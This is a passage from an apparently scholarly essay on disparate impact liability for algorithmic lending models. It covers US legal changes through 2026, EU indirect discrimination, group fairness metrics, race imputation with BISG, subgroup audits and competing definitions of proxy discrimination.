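2. The proxy may be a combination of many weak features that nobody can name or interpret.
3. Plaintiffs who must prove intent, or explain the proxy, will therefore lose against such models.
4. Comparing outcomes requires neither intent nor an explanation.
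5. The defence of necessity protects operators whose disparities have a good reason behind them.

If all five hold, a legal system that wants to stop this kind of discrimination needs liability for effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, makes a version of this argument in its lawsuit against the CFPB. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs warn that models can "bake in" earlier discrimination through the data they learn from. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for disparities. They know the subject well and have also lost business because of the CFPB's rule.

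The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues are good evidence that models find proxies without being instructed to. The claim about comparing outcomes needs two qualifications. First, the plaintiff must know who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts estimate it. Some lenders asked the CFPB whether they could lawfully use such estimates to check their own compliance.

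The other concerns the duty to identify a practice, which can be hard to meet when a model has hundreds of inputs. Under the 1991 Act, a worker who shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process. This provision suits learned models well, but it applies to employment, and a judge in a lending case need not follow it.

The argument's weakest premise is the one about necessity, for the reason Barocas and Selbst give. If being predictive is enough to make a rule necessary, the defence will protect bad proxies along with good reasons. The search for alternatives then matters a great deal, and it is easier with models than with older practices. To learn how a different test performed, Duke Power would have had to hire people with it. A lender can retrain a model on different features and compare the results in an afternoon, and computer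 scientists have developed systematic methods for doing so.

### Objections

Many disparities have innocent causes. If one group has lower incomes on average, any sensible lending rule will refuse more of its members, and that need not be the lender's fault. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump claimed that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. This misdescribes the law. A gap alone has never been enough under *Inclusive Communities*, as the Dallas plaintiffs found, and a lender can justify a rule that measures ability to repay.

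But defendants who would win still have to pay for lawyers and statisticians. In an August notice, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) complained that organisations must investigate disparities they may not know about. Such investigations are costly, but for anyone worried about hidden proxies they are much of the point of the rule, because operators won't find these proxies without looking.

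A second worry is that organisations will adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits. The CFPB expressed concern that lenders would consider forbidden attributes when designing their policies, and HUD argues that the doctrine encourages "racial balancing". The incentive exists because unequal rates are grounds for starting a case. But the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race, and hiring to a quota would itself be disparate treatment. The doctrine's defenders would have Duke Power drop the diploma requirement for everybody, which is different from passing a fixed share of each group. How many organisations quietly use quotas anyway is an empirical question, and the National Fair Housing Alliance accuses the CFPB of answering it with speculation.

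A more fundamental objection is constitutional. An organisation that changes a rule because of its racial effects has acted with race in mind, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection severely restricts this when the government does it or requires it. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact suit. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact doctrine was constitutional. HUD believes that the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made the constitutional problem worse.

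The usual reply is that choosing between neutral rules is different from sorting individuals by race. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court encouraged race-neutral remedies. In 2024 it declined to review a ruling that let a selective public high school in Virginia replace its entrance exam with criteria its board hoped would admit a more diverse class, but declining a case doesn't settle the legal question. I find the distinction persuasive for a lender that replaces postcodes with repayment histories. It is harder to apply to a model trained with a penalty on the racial gap, because race influenced all its weights even though it applies one neutral formula to everyone.

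### The law in late 2026

Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they can and to make enforcing it a low priority. The president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the order's effect varies by field.

| Field | Main federal law | Claims based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Available, since Congress wrote them into the statute |
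| Mortgages and housing | Fair Housing Act | Available under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Rejected by the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | Closed to private plaintiffs since 2001; several agencies have given them up |

The largest change concerns credit. Regulation B had endorsed an "effects test" for lenders since 1977, but a rule the CFPB published on April 22, 2026, removes the test effective July 21. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and the CFPB reads it as containing nothing about effects. Opponents answer that the Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, that a Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act named *Griggs* as a guide, and that bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed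 in 1995 and 1997. The opponents have the stronger historical argument, but the present Supreme Court gives more weight to text, and on the text the question is closer.

Under the new commentary, lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people by protected attribute. This covers a lender who picks a postcode to keep a group out, but not one whose model learned to use postcodes without being directed to. The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging applicants to statements and images. NCLC expects this to hamper redlining cases about where a lender puts its branches and whom it advertises to.

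The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27, asking the court to vacate the rule but not to halt it temporarily. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group brought a second case in Boston on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether judges will accept the CFPB's reading. Judges do not have to accept it, because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes in 2024.

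In housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. The rule was still in place in August, when HUD (2026) reopened the proposal for comments until October 9 and extended the proposal to programmes that receive HUD money. Deleting the rule would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, but tenants and borrowers would have to rely more on private lawsuits, which are expensive when the evidence is statistical. HUD has already told its staff to put intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

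The Supreme Court had barred private suits over the effects of federally funded programmes, so only agencies could enforce disparate impact rules against them. The Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rule in December 2025. The Education Department dropped its own in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department did the same a day later, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

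States have moved the other way. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws, and Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. So an applicant from group B who is refused by the two-postcode lender can still bring a federal claim based on effects if the loan is a mortgage, but for a car loan the applicant's chances may depend on which state the town is in.

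### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar doctrine of indirect discrimination, which the American retreat does not affect. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant has to prove necessity, including that no milder practice would achieve the aim. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove that an alternative exists. This difference could be decisive for learned models because the operator has the model and the data.

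The leading case also involves a neighbourhood. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, an electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up to prevent tampering, while elsewhere it put them at 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her own meter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could bring the claim because she suffered from the same measure as her Roma neighbours. The white buyers whom American underwriters turned away from Black districts were in much the same position.

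### What operators can get past

A claim based on effects works as intended against a model that uses a proxy only because the proxy predicts well, provided the gap in outcomes between groups is large and someone has the group data. The plaintiff does not need access to the model. But winning would not prove that the model used a proxy. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have been unlawful whether or not it stood in for race, because it excluded Black workers and had little to do with the job. The claim also fails if the proxy leaves no gap or a judge accepts it as necessary.

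A lender that can recognise an audit gains less from doing so here than in most tests. The evidence is its decisions about real applicants, so to pass it would have to make real loans, not just behave well when the regulator sends a test file. It can still discourage people from applying, as in the redlining cases, or tamper with the records, so lending data reported by law is better evidence than a sample the lender has picked.

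Training the model against the test is a more promising way to escape it. Suppose the two-postcode lender penalises its model whenever the approval ratio falls below four-fifths. The model could keep approving everyone in the North and approve a random 380 of the 500 applicants in the South. That gives loans to 488 people from A and 392 from B, a ratio of 0.803. All 120 people it refuses live in the South, and 108 of them belong to B. A significance test would still flag the gap, at about nine standard errors, but the lender can add that test to the penalty too.

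The Supreme Court considered a human version of this problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written exam to screen candidates for promotion to supervisor, and 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that Black candidates overall were promoted at a higher rate than white candidates. The Court held that a fair overall result was no defence against claims by candidates the exam had excluded. They could make those claims because the exam was a separate stage with its own pass rate. A learned model may have no such stages. If its parts cannot be separated, a plaintiff can challenge the model as a whole, but can then compare only its overall results, which the model has learned to balance.

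## Group outcome tests and what equal rates can conceal

A lender can approve two groups at equal rates while choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other. Approval rates alone cannot show this, so computer scientists have defined tests that also use loan outcomes. In the formulas below, *G* is an applicant's group, *D* is the decision (1 for approval), *Y* is the outcome (1 for a good risk) and *S* is the model's predicted chance of repayment.

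### Three comparisons

The demographic parity gap needs only decisions and group membership:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) − P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among good risks and, separately, among bad risks:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Of the people who score 0.7, 70 percent should turn out to be good risks, whichever group they belong to:

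P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*.

The two-postcode lender fails all three tests.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 90% | 10% |
| Approved, among good risks | 90% | 10% |
| Approved, among bad risks | 90% | 10% |
| Good risks, among people scored 77% (North) | 80% | 50% |
| Good risks, among people scored 53% (South) | 80% | 50% |

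The lender could attribute the gap among all applicants to the groups' different repayment records. Those records don't explain the gap among good risks, so equalized odds gives better evidence that the model uses the forbidden attribute through proxies. But if group B's credit records contain less information, even a model that doesn't use the attribute in any form will identify fewer of the group's good risks.

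Equalized odds can also catch a lender whose approval rates match across groups. Suppose the lender approves 250 people from each group, picking only good risks from A but choosing at random from B. The parity gap is zero, but the lender has approved 62.5 percent of the good risks in A and 50 percent of those in B. It has also approved half of the bad risks in B and none in A.

Calibration is a poor test of whether a model uses a hidden attribute. The lender's scores fail it because postcode predicts group imperfectly, which makes the scores too low for A and too high for B. If the lender restored the group column, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet the lender would approve all of A and none of B. A model that had fully reconstructed the attribute from other data would also pass.

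Equalized odds and calibration both require outcomes, which lenders observe only for the people they approve, sometimes years later. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) discusses this "selective labels" problem. The two-postcode lender refuses all 500 people in the South, so it would never learn that 265 of them were good risks.

### Why a lender cannot pass every test

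When groups differ in how often they repay, the tests for equalized odds and equal approval rates conflict. Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of good risks and 20 percent of bad risks in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B are good risks, it approves 76 percent of A and 55 percent of B. To close that gap while keeping equalized odds, the lender would have to approve good and bad risks at the same rate, which would make its decisions useless for telling them apart.

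Calibration conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their version requires good risks to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and bad risks to have the same average score, *y*. If the scores are calibrated, the total score in each group equals its number of good risks. For the lender's two groups, this gives

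0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8 and 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction. If the groups had the same share of good risks, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist.

This proof concerns average scores, and the tests are easier to satisfy together for yes-or-no decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates with a single threshold for everyone. Its method removed the difference in error rates from COMPAS, a criminal risk score, while keeping it calibrated. Still, an operator will often have to fail one of the tests, so a single failure is weak evidence of a hidden attribute unless the auditor can explain why that particular test should hold.

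### Estimating race from names and addresses

All these tests require knowing each person's group, which lenders outside the mortgage market are generally not allowed to ask about. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* describes how the agency estimated race instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) that combines a person's surname with their address. The agency relied on such estimates in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans and in several later cases.

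Suppose an applicant named Marlow lives in the South, and the two groups are equally large in the wider population. The calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the surname. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Say that 30 percent of Marlows belong to B.
2. Look up the address. In the South, 90 percent of residents belong to B.
3. For each group, multiply the two shares and divide by the group's share of the population, so as not to count that share twice. This gives 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.54 for B and 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.14 for A.
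4. Rescale the results to add up to 1. The probability that this applicant belongs to B is 0.54 / 0.68, or 79 percent.

A Marlow in the North would have a probability of 4.5 percent. Real applications use about six racial categories and much smaller areas.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. They are often related, because relatives live near one another and because the category "Asian" combines Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese families with different surnames and neighbourhoods. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce the resulting error by adjusting the estimates to match voter-file counts of people with each surname in each place.

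### From estimated race to an estimated gap

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong gap between groups. Auditors commonly either assign each person to their most likely group or count each person fractionally, for example as 0.9 of a member of A and 0.1 of a member of B. Suppose that surnames in the lender's town reveal nothing about group membership, so the auditor has to estimate it from postcodes alone. The table compares the postcode rule with a loan officer who sees each applicant's group and approves only members of A.

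| | True gap | Gap by most likely group | Gap by fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves by postcode | 80 points | 100 points | 80 points |
| Officer approves by group | 100 points | 80 points | 64 points |

Fractional counting works for the postcode rule because the auditor has all the information that the rule uses. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method works only if group makes no further difference to the decision once the auditor has accounted for surname and address. When group does make a further difference, as with the loan officer, fractional counting usually understates the gap. A model with hundreds of inputs will often break this condition too, because its other inputs can reveal more about group than a name and address do.

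McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname has no bearing on the decision among people of the same group in the same place. Suppose that in one postcode, people with one surname are 80 percent B and get loans 32 percent of the time, while people with another are 20 percent B and get loans 68 percent of the time. The only approval rates that fit both surnames are 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. If the two surnames are equally common, fractional counting would estimate this 60-point gap as 22 points. Each surname provides one equation, so with thousands of surnames and only a few groups, the method has more than enough equations to estimate each group's approval rate.

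In North Carolina, where voters report their race, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 percentage points. The usual BISG method estimated 24.1 points, while McCartan and colleagues estimated 48.5. Their assumption fails if a lender reacts to names, or to something names reveal within a racial group, such as country of origin.

Surname-based race imputation also fails for many married women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied six states whose voter files record race. A version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 65 percent of Asian men but only 55 percent of Asian women, partly because many of the women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. In North Carolina, Dasanaike examined Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race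 who shared the new one. Using their earlier surnames raised the share classified correctly from 11 to 51 percent. Women in such couples also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors do not average out. Among Asian voters, BIRDiE's estimate of the gender gap in partisanship was nearly double the actual gap.

Rare surnames cause further errors. The Census Bureau's latest table, released in April 2026, omits surnames held by fewer than 100 people, which together account for about 10 percent of the population. BISG uses only the address for these people. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, found that the table missed 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters and 6 to 11 percent of white voters in North Carolina and Florida. They improved the predictions by training a neural network to estimate the racial make-up of a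 missing name from similar names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that language models, given only names, classify race better than BISG does. This held even for voter files that the states had never posted online, so the models were probably not reproducing records from their training data. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names typical of each group for countries that have no such table.

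Guessing each person's group more accurately does not guarantee a better estimate of the gap, because the remaining errors may still be related to the decisions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Assigning each voter to the most likely racial group mislabelled 32 percent of Black voters as white. On its own, mixing the groups in this way would have cut the Black-white gap in monthly premiums from $2.66 to $1.71. The estimated gap was instead $3.42, because the labelling errors and the premiums both varied by ZIP code. The two-postcode lender's gap grew from 80 points to 100 for the same reason.

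An auditor can avoid false precision by reporting a range. If a lender approves 90 percent of applicants in each postcode, any estimate of the gap from postcodes alone will be zero. But the lender might have refused only members of B, 50 in each postcode, and so approved 100 percent of A and 80 percent of B. The data fit the reverse equally well, so the auditor knows only that the gap is at most 20 points in either direction. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a method for computing such ranges when group data and decisions are in separate datasets.

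### Equal for each group, unequal for subgroups

An auditor who knows everyone's race and sex can still miss a large disparity by checking one attribute at a time. Suppose a lender approves every Black man and every white woman, and no one else.

| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

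The parity gap can be zero for both race and sex even when a system approves 100 percent of applicants in some combinations of race and sex and 0 percent in others. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and compare the pattern to drawing electoral districts for advantage. The pattern can also arise by accident. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods for making models fair often equalised rates for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations.

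With two attributes, the auditor can check all four combinations. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups, because a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore each attribute. Kearns and colleagues score each subgroup by multiplying its share of applicants by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size matters because any imperfect model is unfair to some tiny, contrived subgroup, such as the people it classified wrongly.

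Searching for the worst subgroup amounts to a prediction problem, because membership in a subgroup with an unusual approval rate helps predict the lender's decisions. In the example, guessing the decision from race alone or sex alone is no better than tossing a coin, but guessing that the lender approves Black men and refuses everyone else is right for 300 of the 400 applicants.

Computer scientists call the corresponding task weak agnostic learning. An algorithm receives labelled examples and a family of rules, such as all combinations of attributes. Whenever some rule in the family has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must, with high probability, find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ is positive but can be smaller than ε. It must also run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The task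 is "weak" because the rule only has to beat a coin toss, and "agnostic" because no rule in the family has to fit the examples perfectly.

Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, meaning that an efficient algorithm for one yields an efficient algorithm for the other, with some loss of precision. Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm solves the learning task on every dataset, even for simple families such as combinations of attributes. Under the same assumptions, no efficient algorithm can audit every dataset for these families either.

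This result rules out a fast audit that is guaranteed to work on all data, but a particular lender's data may still be easy to audit. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case. If such a method can predict a lender's decisions from the protected attributes, it also identifies a subgroup that is treated unfairly, and anyone can then verify the finding by counting approvals. A search that finds no such subgroup is less conclusive, because the method may have missed one. An operator would want its model to be hard to audit, but a proof that hard cases exist does not show how to build one that is also profitable.

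Missing data is often a more immediate obstacle than computation. Subgroup audits need several attributes for each person, and if the auditor has to estimate race from surnames, the estimates are least reliable for some of the subgroups of most interest, such as Asian women.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An auditor who has found a gap can ask whether the operator could have avoided it. Many models for the same prediction task are about equally accurate but make their mistakes about different people, so some have smaller group gaps than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms should have to search for such models before using one that has a disparate impact. Firms already try many versions of a model to improve its accuracy, and they could compare group gaps at the same time. The proposal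 relied partly on the federal effects test for credit, which the CFPB has since removed.

A monitor appointed by agreement tried such a search at Upstart, whose model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white ones. The monitor tested every subset of the model's input features and varied its training settings. Several alternatives had smaller gaps and accuracy within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models. Identifying the alternatives had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend one. The two sides never agreed on how close in accuracy an alternative had to be, which the law leaves unclear.

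Firms sometimes reply that narrowing the gap must reduce accuracy. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is mathematically true, and their reasoning applies to the two-postcode lender, which earns $2,000 on a good loan and loses $3,000 on a bad one. With perfect foresight, it would approve only the 650 good risks and earn $1.3 million. If it then refused 150 good risks from A to equalise approval rates, it would still earn $1 million. The postcode rule earns $425,000, so it is mathematically possible for the lender to close the gap without reducing its present profit. But the lender may not have the data to identify enough good risks, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be possible in principle without being available.

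They also show that a model can have good figures on existing data without being a good alternative. For example, a rule could approve exactly those people in the old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap in approval rates between groups of newer applicants, but it would be useless for lending. Their definition therefore requires that an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on new applicants. Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in the worst case, but a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close.

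How much a search reduces the gap depends on the type of model and the dataset. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random resamples of the Adult income data, chose the one out of 100 with the smallest gap, and tested it on new data. The gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests, a method that combines many trees. The logistic regression became less useful as a predictor, while the random forest improved slightly. On a smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no significant reduction.

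Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the complaint that a search could go on forever. After each new model, their procedure calculates an upper limit on how much the next one can be expected to reduce the gap. The firm stops when that limit falls below a threshold based on the cost of training, and can show the calculation to a court. Across thousands of models, the largest and smallest gaps were often about 20 percent apart, while accuracy varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They trained on samples of 3,000 records. With the much larger datasets that lenders use, they expect models to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

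These searches select models by the size of the gap and don't have to identify a proxy. The selected model may therefore rely less on postcode, or it may rely on postcode just as much and offset the effect elsewhere.

### When the operator optimizes the measured gap

Group outcome tests are a good first step for detecting a model that uses a proxy only because the proxy predicts well. A gap as large as the two-postcode lender's is easy to detect even when group membership is estimated, but the tests cannot show which feature is responsible.

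A firm that chose its model by searching for the smallest gap between groups has already optimized for the parity test. Part of the chosen model's small gap will be due to luck, so an auditor should measure the gap again on new applicants. If it stays small, the firm has reduced a real disparity, but the result is no longer evidence that the model doesn't use group membership.

Checking many subgroups makes evasion harder, although an operator can train against those checks as well. Kearns and colleagues built a training method in which one algorithm adjusts the model while another looks for the subgroup the model treats worst. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, it produced models that had nearly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups and kept some predictive value. Passing such an audit rules out much more than passing a test on race alone, but a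 masked proxy can still pass by cancelling its effects across permitted features that aren't used to define the subgroups.

An operator can also exploit errors in estimated race. If the auditor assigns people to groups by postcode, the 50 members of B who live in the North are counted as members of A, so refusing them lowers A's measured approval rate. Training a model to reduce the measured gap can therefore reward it for refusing those people, provided its other inputs can identify them. The lender with 90 percent approval in each postcode could reach its hidden 20-point gap this way. Self-reported group data would reveal the gap.

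An operator that knows it may be audited gains little from that knowledge under group outcome tests, unless it can falsify the records of its decisions about real applicants. The same is true of legal claims based on effects.

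## When a correlated feature counts as a proxy

An auditor needs a definition of a proxy to show that a feature stands in for group membership, but published definitions differ. Ceccon and colleagues use the loosest one, which counts any feature that correlates with a protected attribute as a proxy. Almost everything correlates with race or sex to some degree, so a lender that had to drop every such feature would have little left to base decisions on.

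Requiring a strong correlation would not reliably identify proxies. In an example from Tschantz, a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race. A doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race, however strong the correlation, because the allele has far more to do with the disease than race does. The strength of a correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to group membership in Georgia as a whole but closely related to it in Atlanta. An auditor who can choose both the population and the measure could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy.

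### Seven elements

Tschantz breaks earlier definitions into seven elements, which authors combine in different ways. The case of the lender with two postcodes has all seven.

| Element | Meaning | At the two-postcode lender |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature can recreate the forbidden attribute | Postcode identifies group nine times in ten |
| Use | The feature helps to produce the decision | Changing the postcode changes the decision |
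| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | The lender deleted the group column |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions correlate with the attribute | 90% of A and 10% of B get loans |
| Consequential use | Using the feature produces that correlation | Without postcode, the model would approve everyone |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it can recreate the attribute | Postcode predicts repayment only through group |
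| Substitution | The model uses the feature because it cannot use the attribute | With the group column restored, postcode would add nothing |

Few real cases are this clear. Tschantz thinks the term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of the elements hold, but finds no cutoff and endorses no single definition. A ban on proxy discrimination as such would either need an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification.

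People often run together three different claims about a proxy:

- The forbidden attribute can be inferred from the permitted data.
- The system uses the attribute, by way of the data that reveal it.
- That use is wrong.

A system's data can reveal an attribute that the system doesn't use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face images, from which an algorithm could probably predict skin colour even if no face-recognition system used it to anyone's disadvantage. Using an attribute through a proxy is also not always wrong. An office that refused driving licences to everyone in ninth grade would be using school year as a proxy for age, but few people object to a minimum driving age.

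### Five test cases

The rival definitions are easiest to compare on the same cases:

1. **Postcode.** The two-postcode lender approves everyone in the North and no one in the South.
2. **Income.** A lender refuses people with low incomes, who repay less often in both groups. Members of B earn less on average, partly because employers have discriminated against them.
3. **Height.** A warehouse hires people who are tall enough to reach its top shelves, and so hires more men than women.
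4. **The cannery, found by a model.** A lender's model refuses people who work at a certain cannery. Most of them belong to B, because the cannery is in B's part of a segregated town. It is also laying off staff, so its workers often default, whichever group they belong to.
5. **The cannery, chosen by a manager.** A manager who dislikes members of B refuses cannery workers in order to keep B out. The manager knows nothing of the layoffs, but the rule turns out to predict defaults well.

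The two cannery lenders make identical decisions. If correlation is enough, all five features are proxies.

### Where a feature's usefulness comes from

Prince and Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from its link to the protected group. It may be useful because it improves predictions or because it lets someone exclude the group covertly. The Facebook group in their insurance example campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing, so membership reveals both race and genetic risk. They consider membership a proxy for genetic information but probably not for race, because it would predict claims equally well if the insurer controlled for race. Cannery work in the cannery model is likewise probably not a proxy for group membership, because cannery workers default more often within each group. The manager's rule is a proxy because the manager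 uses it to exclude B.

Where usefulness means predictive power, an analyst can measure how much of it comes from group. At the two-postcode lender, the repayment rate is 24 percentage points higher in the North than in the South. Members of A repay 30 points more often than members of B, and A's share of applicants is 80 points higher in the North. Group therefore accounts for 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, the entire difference. Suppose the North is also richer, and members of both groups repay 10 points more often there. A model that uses only postcode then estimates a difference of 34 points, which falls to 10 when the analyst adds group. Statisticians call the other 24 points omitted variable bias. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes measuring this shift to check compliance with New York's insurance rules, which require insurers to show that their data do not serve as a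 proxy for protected classes.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that Prince and Schwarcz would fail to count postcode as a proxy in a town like this one, because it still predicts repayment after controlling for race. Her objection assumes that a feature is a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from race. Under the wording "at least in part", 24 points out of 34 is easily enough. But Prince and Schwarcz suggest the stricter reading when they say that the Facebook group would "cease to be predictive" after controlling for genetic risk.

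The looser reading is also hard to apply. If group predicts repayment even slightly among people with equal incomes, adding group to the model will shift the effect of income. Income would then be a proxy to a small degree, and someone would have to decide how large a shift matters.

The test can also mislead when features overlap. Tschantz describes two identical features and a common method, ridge regression, that divides the weight equally between them. Each feature has a weight of 1 on its own and 0.5 when the other is present, so each looks like a proxy for the other. Sharma objects that a feature's status depends on what the model predicts, so a lender cannot assess it once for every purpose. This dependence is inconvenient but seems right, since a sickle-cell test is a reasonable basis for predicting anaemia but would be a suspicious one for hiring accountants.

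On this view, height is not a proxy for sex, because it predicts who can reach the shelves among men and among women. Prince and Schwarcz consider an employer that needs tall workers but has no data on height. Sex would then help predict performance, and a model barred from using sex could rely on Netflix viewing habits that reveal it. The viewing habits are a proxy for sex, which stands in for height, so neither would help the model if the employer measured applicants' height. The gene that causes Huntington's disease is different, because its predictive power does not come from another variable that the model could legitimately use instead. A model denied the genetic test will still draw on any other signs of the gene in its data.

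### A causal definition

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxies using a graph in which the analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. A proxy is any variable downstream of the attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy", typically because the analyst thinks it should not affect the decision.

Their main example has four variables. In a lending version, they could be group *G*, postcode *P*, wealth *W* and the model's score *S*, with these arrows:

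*G* → *P*, *G* → *W*, *P* → *W*, *P* → *S*, *W* → *S*.

Group affects where people live and how wealthy they are, postcode affects wealth through house prices, and the model uses both postcode and wealth. The model is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two postcodes *p* and *p*′,

Pr(*S* | do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*S* | do(*P* = *p*′)).

The "do" means that the analyst imagines moving people to a postcode and letting their wealth change as a result, which differs from comparing people who already live in different places. Suppose that *W* = *aG* + *bP* + noise and that the score is *S* = *cP* + *dW*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

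*S* = (*c* + *db*)*P* + *d*(*aG* + noise).

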